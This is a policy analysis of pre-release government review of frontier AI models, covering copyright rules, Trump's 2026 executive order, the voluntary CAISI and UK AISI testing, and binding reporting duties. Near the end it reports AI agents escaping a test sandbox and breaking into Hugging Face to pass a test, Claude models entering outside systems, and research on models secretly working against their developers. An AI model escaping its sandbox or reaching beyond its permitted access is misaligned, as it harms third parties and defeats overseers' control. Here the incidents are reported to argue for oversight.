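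Under the Act, the European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But according to the Act's preamble, the Commission's AI Office should monitor compliance without assessing the training data work by work. An official can therefore object to a missing policy or an empty summary, but is not expected to decide whether the developer was entitled to use a particular novel. The novelist may not find the book in the summary either, since a list of large datasets and websites doesn't name every work in them.

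China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to use training data from lawful sources and not to infringe others' intellectual property. A 2024 technical document that supports the country's clearance procedure added a numerical test. Inspectors should read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96% acceptable, so a sample of 4,000 could include 160 faulty items and still pass. They look for many faults besides infringement, including political content. The test would probably miss most copyright problems, because a page of text looks the same whether or not the developer had permission to use it.

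### The American courts

The United States has no copyright check before release. Rights holders sue afterwards, and developers usually answer that training is fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on how a use changes the original work and affects its market.

| Case | Ruling or event | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Authors v. Anthropic | In June 2025 a judge found training to be fair use, but not the keeping of a pirated library | $1.5 billion settlement, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works |
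| Authors v. Meta | In June 2025 a different judge ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown harm to their market | 13 authors |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence | In February 2025 a judge rejected fair use for a legal research tool that did not generate text; Ross appealed | 2,243 legal summaries infringed |
| New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft | In January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over chat records | 20 million conversations |

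Anthropic's settlement, which won preliminary approval in September 2025, shows how much can depend on a company's records. The judge accepted training on books that the company had bought and scanned, but it faced damages for downloading millions of books from pirate sites. An inspector with access to the company's files could have found the pirated copies before release. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so the company could in theory have owed over $70 billion.

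Meta won its case, but the judge wrote that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He faulted the authors who sued for failing to prove that Llama would harm their sales, so a future plaintiff with better evidence might win.

Courts can demand evidence that a reviewer in a voluntary framework can't, but they are slow. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and the dispute over the 20 million conversations was still going on two years later. By then OpenAI had released several new generations of models.

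European judges have also disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures used in training. A week later, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and therefore contained copies of them. If the Munich view prevails, publishing the weights of such a model could count as distributing the lyrics.

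### Whether copyright belongs in a release review

The main argument for checking copyright before release is that the harm is hard to undo afterwards. No reliable method can remove one book's influence from a finished model, and retraining from scratch can cost as much as the original run. Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy the pirated files, but not the models it had trained. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, even if it loses in court. Authors also struggle to protect themselves, because most can't find out whether a company used their work until they sue.

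Opponents can reply that a copyright review would require officials to settle a question on which judges disagree. A tester can observe whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but fair use depends on arguments about purpose and market harm, and that harm has mostly not happened yet when a model is awaiting release. The NSA staff who review cyber capabilities have no special knowledge of publishing contracts. If they also had to review copyright within the 30 days that the American order allows, they would have less time for security tests. Waiting for a court is also more tolerable in a copyright dispute than after an attack on a hospital, because money can compensate an author for a lost sale.

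These objections are persuasive against asking a reviewer to rule on fair use, but much weaker against asking to see the records. An official can establish whether a developer kept a list of its sources, obeyed robots.txt or downloaded a pirate library without taking a position on whether training is lawful. The European rules come close to this approach, although they rely more on published summaries than on inspection. A separate copyright office could inspect the records during training, when the company can still remove a dataset cheaply and the security testers do not yet have a finished model to examine.

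## The case against any government gate before release

Many American investors, policy researchers and civil libertarians don't think a developer should need an official's permission to release a model, whatever officials can learn by examining it. They would rather the law deal with whoever causes harm.

In the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, senior fellow Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation" over a "mother, may I" approach in which inventors have to ask first. Under permissionless innovation, as Winter and Bullock summarise it in *Radical Optionality*, the government would enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself.

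The best-connected opponent of any government gate is David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and still co-chairs his council on science and technology. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes him crediting permissionless innovation with America's success on the internet. He wants to address AI's risks "in a targeted way" and warns that approval rules would help China.

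Opponents of a gate can still support testing. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, asks Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models, but he opposes giving the government a veto over release once it has the results.

A veto would burden developers of open-weight models most. Nobody can take back published weights, so a cautious official has more reason to refuse a release. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta published the Llama weights, argued in a 2024 essay that open models would be safer than closed ones because more people could examine them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

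### The order Trump put off signing

On 20 May 2026, the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks had called the president that morning.

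Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier in the week that he would not oppose the order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Politico report that he then told Trump he feared voluntary vetting would work as a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. Trump said that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

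Both the industry and Trump's party were divided. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated their support, and more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had just asked him to require testing and approval of powerful models. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 87% of Republican voters wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security.

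The draft made participation voluntary. A developer could ask whether its model counted as a covered frontier model and, if so, could give the government access up to 90 days before release. One clause ruled out mandatory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but accepted that developers who took part would release their models later than those who didn't, and that officials who helped choose the early users could favour some companies. Axios also reports industry doubts about the Treasury's leading role in finding software flaws, and about whether developers could share a model with allied governments during the 90 days.

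Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR Group found two notable differences between the texts:

| | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model; some industry officials had wanted 14 |
| Consultation with the Commerce Department | Directly with the director of NIST | With the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST |

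Sean Cooksey of BGR concluded that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war", because Trump had signed practically the same document. Sacks defended the result, and NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes him saying that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. But a similar assurance in the May draft hadn't satisfied him.

Ten days after the signing, the government issued the export control directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Londoño called the result "a licensing system in disguise" in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. The left-leaning Center for American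 Progress made a similar criticism.

These events partly confirm Sacks's fear that a voluntary system would become mandatory. But the government would have had its export control powers even if Trump had never signed the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that, without an agreed process, officials would intervene case by case, without stable terms. Londoño, who opposes drug-style approval for AI, now thinks the informal system may be worse, since a formal one would at least require published reasons and a chance to appeal. He wants Congress to pass clear rules that apply only to significant risks.

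### Courts instead of inspectors

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), proposes relying on lawsuits and reputation instead of government review. A company that may have to pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to be careful before release. Lyons cites Anthropic's voluntary restriction of Mythos Preview as an example of such care. Each lawsuit also shows which abilities and design choices injured someone, so the industry can build standards from experience without having to predict every use of a model in advance.

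Criminal law already applies to people who misuse AI models. Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whatever software the intruder used, and the June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled intrusions. Coleman (2026), in a presentation to Kentucky legislators for the free-speech group FIRE, argued that existing laws on fraud, defamation and discrimination also apply when someone uses AI.

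A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, which limits how well liability can deter carelessness. If a careless release could cause $500 billion of damage and the developer had assets of $50 billion, the developer would bear at most a tenth of the loss and would have too little reason to spend money on preventing it. Payment also can't help people who have died in an epidemic. Compulsory insurance would make more money available, but the developer would then have to satisfy an insurer before release.

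Victims may also struggle to prove their case. A hospital may never find out which model an intruder used, especially if the intruder ran an open-weight model on a private computer, where the developer keeps no logs. Even if the hospital can prove which model it was, the developer can answer that a criminal chose to commit the attack. Prosecution does little to deter hackers who work for a foreign state and never enter the United States.

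Some groups that oppose approval also want to limit liability. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025) opposes special liability rules for AI, preferring general law, and FIRE opposes "broad liability for an AI model's possible output". These positions are consistent with relying on ordinary courts, but they weaken the threat of lawsuits that is supposed to make developers careful. Relying on liability is most convincing for harms that are common, limited and easy to trace, such as a chatbot defaming someone, but a large cyberattack or an engineered disease is none of these.

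### Prior restraint and the Bernstein case

The free-speech argument rests on the difference between punishing a publication afterwards and forbidding it in advance, which American law calls prior restraint. Courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment. They especially distrust licences that an official can refuse at will, because the official may suppress views he dislikes and writers may censor themselves to avoid a refusal. Castro argues that AI models are closer to publications than to medicines. He notes that the government reviews books by former national security officials before publication, and that even this narrow system has produced years of disputes.

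Opponents of a gate can point to a dispute over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and wrote it as human-readable source code. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, it replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995, and the next year a federal judge held that source code was speech.

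An appeals court panel upheld her judgment by two votes to one. The Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) describes rules that let officials refuse a licence whenever export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, and gave them no more specific guidance. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. Posting the code online could count as exporting it, although the government did not restrict the same code in a printed book. The rules also treated showing software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is how the June 2026 directive could apply to Anthropic's own employees.

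According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew its 1999 opinion in Bernstein's favor so that it could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In 2003 the original judge ruled against Bernstein because he no longer had standing to sue. The withdrawn opinion is not a binding precedent, though its reasoning may still persuade other judges.

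That opinion was also about source code, which programmers write partly for one another. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that weights are more like object code, the version of a program that only a machine uses. People don't use weights to explain ideas to each other. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training but probably not the weights. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which takes the danger of AI very seriously. On its page about the work, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the institute calls it a starting point.

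A model's answers have a better claim to First Amendment protection. The Cato Institute argues that "AI tools are speech" because they express their developers' choices and help users express themselves. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that most current proposals to regulate what AI says would fail in court. Mark and Scher agree in part. They expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as that person's protected speech. The conservative America First Policy Institute questions whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's conversations. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined, at that early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

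The government may be able to license models even if they are partly speech. It already licenses aircraft designs and nuclear reactors, whose plans also communicate ideas, because of what the finished machines can do. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code can be expressive but still upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. A model that takes over a company's network is also taking an action, whether or not the text it writes along the way counts as speech. Mark and Scher think a licensing system could survive a free-speech challenge if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review.

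The present American review would need changes to meet those conditions, because its threshold is classified and it gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. If Congress made the review compulsory without those changes, developers would face some of the same problems as Bernstein, who couldn't find out what the rules required or challenge a refusal before a judge.

### Benefits that officials can't see

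Opponents also argue that officials don't know what the public loses while a model waits for approval, because a scientist may find a use that neither the developer nor the reviewer thought of. An article in Lawfare warns that rules keeping new firms out deprive the public of "new tools, cures, and fixes". The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that approval has held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI.

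Officials also have a personal reason to be too cautious. Suppose an official believes that a model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that costs $10 billion, and that delaying its release by three months would prevent the attack but cost users $500 million. The official should approve the model, because the expected damage from release is $100 million, less than the cost of delay. But if the attack happens, the official can be blamed for approving the model. An official who delays it is unlikely to be blamed, because nobody can identify the people harmed by the delay, such as a patient whose treatment came three months late.

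The same calculation can also justify caution. If the attack would cost $100 billion, the expected damage rises to $1 billion, twice the cost of waiting. Lyons would object that nobody can know the 1% probability, but then the developer deciding on release can't know it either. He also argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed, while a model responds to a nearly infinite range of requests, so a certificate of safety would mostly give false comfort. This is a good reason not to certify a model as safe in general, but testers can still find particular dangers, as UK AISI has done with hacking.

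In a newsletter on the site of the advocacy group Encode, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that many of the worst risks come from developers' internal use of their models. Barriers to release would leave those risks in place and delay outside experts' access. Giving reviewers access during internal use would address part of her concern, but independent researchers would still have to wait.

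A government can reduce the knowledge problem by limiting review to a few national-security dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Reviewers would then have no reason to judge whether a model is useful, accurate or politically balanced, and most models would pass quickly or never need review. This is close to the targeted approach Sacks says he wants, except that he doesn't want release to depend on the result of the review.

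His allies doubt that a narrow review would stay narrow. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, says a light registration requirement in China grew into a veto. It also fears that a president could extract concessions from a company whose revenue depends on his approval. Congress could write the permitted grounds for refusal into the statute and give the law an expiry date, so legislators would have to vote again to keep it.

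## The case for voluntary review, and how the United States and Britain practise it

The James Madison Institute fears that a government approval requirement would become a political tool, but it does not object to voluntary testing by CAISI. It cites a proposal by Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, under which developers would agree to share any model with materially new abilities with CAISI a few weeks before public release. Officials could then look for threats and organise a response through existing channels, while the developer would still decide when to release.

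### Why begin with agreements

An agreement can take effect as soon as both sides sign it. A compulsory scheme takes longer in the United States because a president can't create one alone. The law and policy journal Just Security argues that Trump would have needed an existing statute or a new one, and that the courts would quickly have stopped a permit scheme that lacked one. Congress has not passed a licensing law, more than three years after Altman asked the Senate for licensing. Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework, and the White House says they finished on time.

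Agreements are also easier to change than laws. Biden's order relied on a count of arithmetic operations in training, and so does the EU's AI Act, with a threshold ten times lower. De Mooy (2026) explains in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* how such a threshold goes out of date. A developer can keep a training run just under it, better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of computing, and additional training that takes little computing can give a finished model new skills. Officials working under an agreement can replace a test as soon as they see it has become too easy. UK AISI did this by building the Zero Energy range when models outgrew its narrow hacking tasks. A legislature can get some of the same flexibility by leaving the technical details to an agency, so this is a better argument against fixed thresholds than against laws in general.

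A developer knows things about its model that an outsider would struggle to discover in a few weeks, such as which tools bring out its best performance and where the safeguards failed in internal tests. A company that could lose a licence over a bad finding has a reason to answer only the questions it must. Under a voluntary arrangement, companies have less to fear from being open. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of Trump's AI task force, wants a dialogue with companies that is "candid and comprehensive" and doesn't hold back development. But a company can still leave out embarrassing facts, and officials without legal powers can't demand them.

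For security officials, the most important benefit of early access to a model is time to repair software. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in software that thousands of small banks use. If officials get the model a month early, they can run it on that software, warn the supplier and distribute a repair before criminals have a similar tool. They don't need the power to block the release, because the month is useful even if the model comes out on schedule. Blocking one company's model also would not stop a competitor from reaching the same ability, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 soon after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

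This argument is much weaker for biology. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the repair to every customer, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine during a 30-day review. An early warning about a model that helps novices make a virus is useful mainly if someone then changes or delays the model. In a voluntary system, the developer has to agree to that.

Fear of attacks on banks helped win support for oversight inside the Trump administration. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could cause havoc in the banking system. A White House team had consulted executives and spent months negotiating more oversight. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, were surprised and unhappy when Sacks persuaded Trump to drop the May order.

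Altman is probably the best-known supporter of voluntary review in industry. He said in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, called the process "productive", and predicted that close work with the safety institutes of the United States, Britain and other countries would become more important as models improve. Supporting voluntary review is compatible with favouring licensing, as he did in 2023. Voluntary review appeals both to people who want nothing stricter and to people who want something in place while they argue for a law.

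The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways a voluntary design could leave gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the danger. Officials can improve the criteria and ask for more time, but the agreement gives them no remedy if a company refuses.

### CAISI's agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements with NIST, CAISI's parent institute, in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The 2024 agreements also cover the period after release, so testers can return to a model once customers are using it.

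The agreements support the case for voluntary review because they needed no legislation, survived the change from Biden to Trump, and led to at least one quick fix, to ChatGPT Agent. Their main weakness was secrecy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. According to De Mooy, a few days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

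That order also shifted responsibility for American review towards the security agencies. The NSA's director decides which models need special treatment, and the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security jointly design the system. NIST has only a consulting role. A developer may therefore deal with CAISI under its own agreement and with the NSA under the order.

### What the order asks of a developer

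According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made the review mandatory. Section 3 of the final text describes a voluntary process.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model. Officials answer with the help of a classified benchmarking process that measures advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The government can share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may learn that its model is covered without learning where the threshold is. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that gave excellent advice on growing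 a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't specify what tests officials should run, and it doesn't require the developer to wait for their conclusions or follow their advice.

The 30 days in the White House order count back from the day when selected outsiders first get the model, as Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) correctly explains. Descriptions of the order often get this wrong. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* says the government sees models up to 30 days before companies release them, which a reader would naturally take to mean public release, and De Mooy's summary is similar. If a developer plans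 to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 December, the government's window opens on 1 September, a month before anyone else outside the company gets the model and three months before the public does.

The difference matters most for a model like Mythos Preview, which was released to selected partners but never put on general sale. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, the window for that model would never have opened. Under the actual wording, it could have opened around 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model, so the developer would have to involve the government while it was still finding out what the model could do.

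The government and the developer can then choose the trusted partners together. The order presents this as a way to strengthen critical infrastructure. Another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations run important systems but can't afford large security teams, and a developer choosing partners alone might think first of its biggest customers.

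Joint selection also gives officials an opportunity for favouritism. Londoño warned in comments quoted by Tom's Hardware that the government could use joint selection against companies it is in conflict with. It was already in conflict with Anthropic, which was suing to overturn the Defense Department's decision earlier in 2026 to label it a supply chain risk. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to detect without published criteria.

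Another part of the order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, including those that early access reveals, with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse should coordinate the search for flaws, check that they are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the repairs. Without coordination, ten organisations with the same model might all report the same flaw to one overworked software maintainer. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding for the 2027 financial year. If the clearinghouse can't keep up, officials may learn about flaws earlier without getting them repaired any sooner.

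Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. This is narrower than Sacks's claim that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime. The clause limits what officials can do under section 3, and another provision preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The government could therefore use export controls against Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order's wording, although the Center for American Progress thinks it contradicted the promise.

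### The secret framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August 2026 that officials had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. The order had required the benchmark to be classified but had no provision for keeping the framework secret.

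Much of what the public knows about the document comes from leaks. The day after Constantin's report, the White House went through the framework with staff from leading technology companies. Three anonymous sources familiar with the policy then told Politico that it would apply to the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). No published text confirms the exemption.

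A week later Wired reported that the exemption might be temporary. According to a Russian summary of the article, *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), the White House planned to include open models once they matched the most advanced closed ones, such as Mythos and GPT-5.6. Wired's sources, who included a White House representative and people familiar with the discussions, expected the change within months. The White House had not published a revised text or a threshold for open models.

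The two reports are compatible. In August, the best open models were still behind the leading closed ones at hacking, so reviewing them first would have used scarce testers on the less dangerous models. But the exemption needs to end before an open model catches up. A review would also be hard to apply to Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models and have little reason to send them to the NSA.

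By September, groups on the left and right were asking the White House to publish the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, so mostly large companies knew the rules. According to CBS News, neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or say that one took place. The public knows about the review of Astra because Altman chose to mention it.

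De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that pre-release security review is reasonable and that some test details should stay secret. She compares the framework with export controls. Under those, the government has long published technical limits, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping its own methods classified. She asks five questions about whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could understand how the system works.

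| De Mooy's question | What the public knows | What she proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those over a classified threshold for hacking ability | Publish the kinds of ability that trigger review and the standard of evidence |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, with no public rule on extensions | Set a maximum, after which the developer may release unless the government invokes another legal power |
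| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations had it in August; the selection criteria are secret | Publish the criteria and say who decides |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order creates no right that a court can enforce | Give written reasons and allow an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | Nobody has to publish anything | Release yearly figures on reviews and outcomes, and announce restrictions promptly |

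Most of these proposals would reveal little that the government needs to keep secret. A yearly count of reviews doesn't show an attacker how to use a model, and the government can give a developer written reasons without publishing them. The first question is harder because a precise public threshold could help a developer train a model to score just below it. De Mooy proposes publishing the categories of ability and keeping the detailed tests secret.

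She also suggests that the government could encourage companies to take part by letting them announce that a model had completed the review, which might reassure banks and hospitals thinking of buying it. Smaller developers would then have a reason to take part too, provided they could get a review. Explaining what the review covers would also become more important, since customers might mistake a test of hacking ability for a general certificate of safety.

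The framework was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers, who has a copy, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the system de facto licensing. He would still have Congress let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts.

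### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the next American agreement, the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company can break it without legal consequences.

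At first the signatories had no public timetable. They agreed on one at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will check that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to meet and review its compliance.

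The companies at the meeting were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not attend. The milestones don't include giving the government a model before release. The accord therefore adds to the June order without replacing it, and a company can join one without the other.

IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November, before the December meeting, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under the accord. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful results. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the existing safeguards would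 detect this. The evaluators can see training data, source code and earlier versions of a model, which is far more than reviewers usually get with a finished product. However, OpenAI chose the evaluators itself, and it announced the arrangement in the same week that California sued the company over its safety record.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's policy. Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance among the members and David Sacks, one of the best-known opponents of requiring government approval before release, as an outside participant.

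The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the dangers of too much regulation, among other subjects. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) counts from the adoption of the Force's charter on 15 October, which would make the report due around 12 February 2027. The Force has also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, a much wider range than the June order's classified benchmark covers.

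The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, but it may later recommend one. Under its reported charter, it must consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's vice chair, is building a reporting system. According to MeriTalk, Clayton explained why the task force is considering mandatory reports by citing an incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He says that companies are responsible for what their products do.

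Two Democrats in Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubt that a task force will protect anyone. Trahan objects that it has no lasting strategy backed by Congress. A later president could abolish the Force as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

### How UK AISI gets in

British testers have no statutory power to demand a model either. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that its "trusted relationships" with developers let it test models that represent jumps in the industry's capabilities. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that he cited Astra as an example of a model AISI had tested before release.

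Developers have practical reasons to agree to voluntary review. AISI has specialists and test networks that would be expensive to duplicate, and it can tell a company about a weakness before customers or criminals find it. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. A developer also gets an independent assessment that it can cite to customers and other governments. AISI has no right to access a developer's next model, so it has to remain useful and keep developers' trust.

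AISI is much more open than the American framework. It names the models it tests, gives their success rates and describes the conditions that made a test easier or harder. It also published an account of its own July incident. The public can learn from AISI how Astra did against a simulated company network, but can't find out what the NSA concluded about the same model.

AISI depends on the developers, which could make it reluctant to publish bad news. The Astra case is somewhat reassuring. AISI published an unflattering report on the model in September, and in December it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled. It could hardly have obtained those results without OpenAI's help, so the September report evidently didn't end the relationship, though other developers might react differently.

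The greater threat to AISI's access in 2026 came from the US government. Politico reported in September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. An American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems first and had followed this policy for every new frontier model.

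Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model. The American request was for a delay, and AISI's December report shows that the institute did not lose access to every new model. But a delay of a few weeks can last until release, and British officials would then be testing a model the public already had.

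The British government said that AISI was still working closely with the United States and with both companies. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had just told the United Nations that AISI should play a leading role in AI safety. He also wanted a single set of global principles, but Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

Britain has considered putting its system into law. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but its government has not introduced a frontier AI bill. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Such a law could also cover harms that AISI does not test for, such as AI systems discriminating against job applicants.

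A law could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain. A company would then have to choose between giving AISI access and giving up British customers, which is more pressure than AISI can apply now. But the law would not secure access if the US government used export controls to forbid an American developer from sharing a model. The developer would probably keep the model out of Britain, so AISI would still not have tested it, although people in Britain would at least be unable to buy it from the developer.

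### Japan and Singapore

Japan and Singapore also rely mainly on cooperation. Japan's AI law of 2025 asks businesses to cooperate with government policy but sets no fines for those that don't, and the country's AI safety institute publishes guidance on evaluating models. Singapore offers companies voluntary governance frameworks and a testing toolkit called AI Verify, and it takes part in joint tests with other countries' institutes. Like Britain and the United States, neither country requires a licence for general-purpose models. Both have put more effort into shared methods and guidance than into examining each new frontier model before release, partly because American and Chinese companies build most of those models.

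## The case for binding duties without a licence

A developer can refuse to work with the testing institutes of Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States without being fined. The EU, South Korea and several American states have passed laws that limit this freedom. Under these laws, the developer of a large enough model must assess its dangers, tell the authorities or the public what it found, and report serious accidents, but it still decides when to release the model.

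People who favour binding duties without a licence mostly want to stop companies from withholding bad news. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents escaped from the test environment through an unknown software flaw. They broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, apparently looking for information that would help them pass the test. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, Anthropic then searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. The public learned of those cases because Anthropic looked for them and chose to publish the result. Under a reporting duty, a company that found such a case would be legally required to report it.

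Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman from Indiana, said that week that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Her statement appeared in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote a federal bill they both support.

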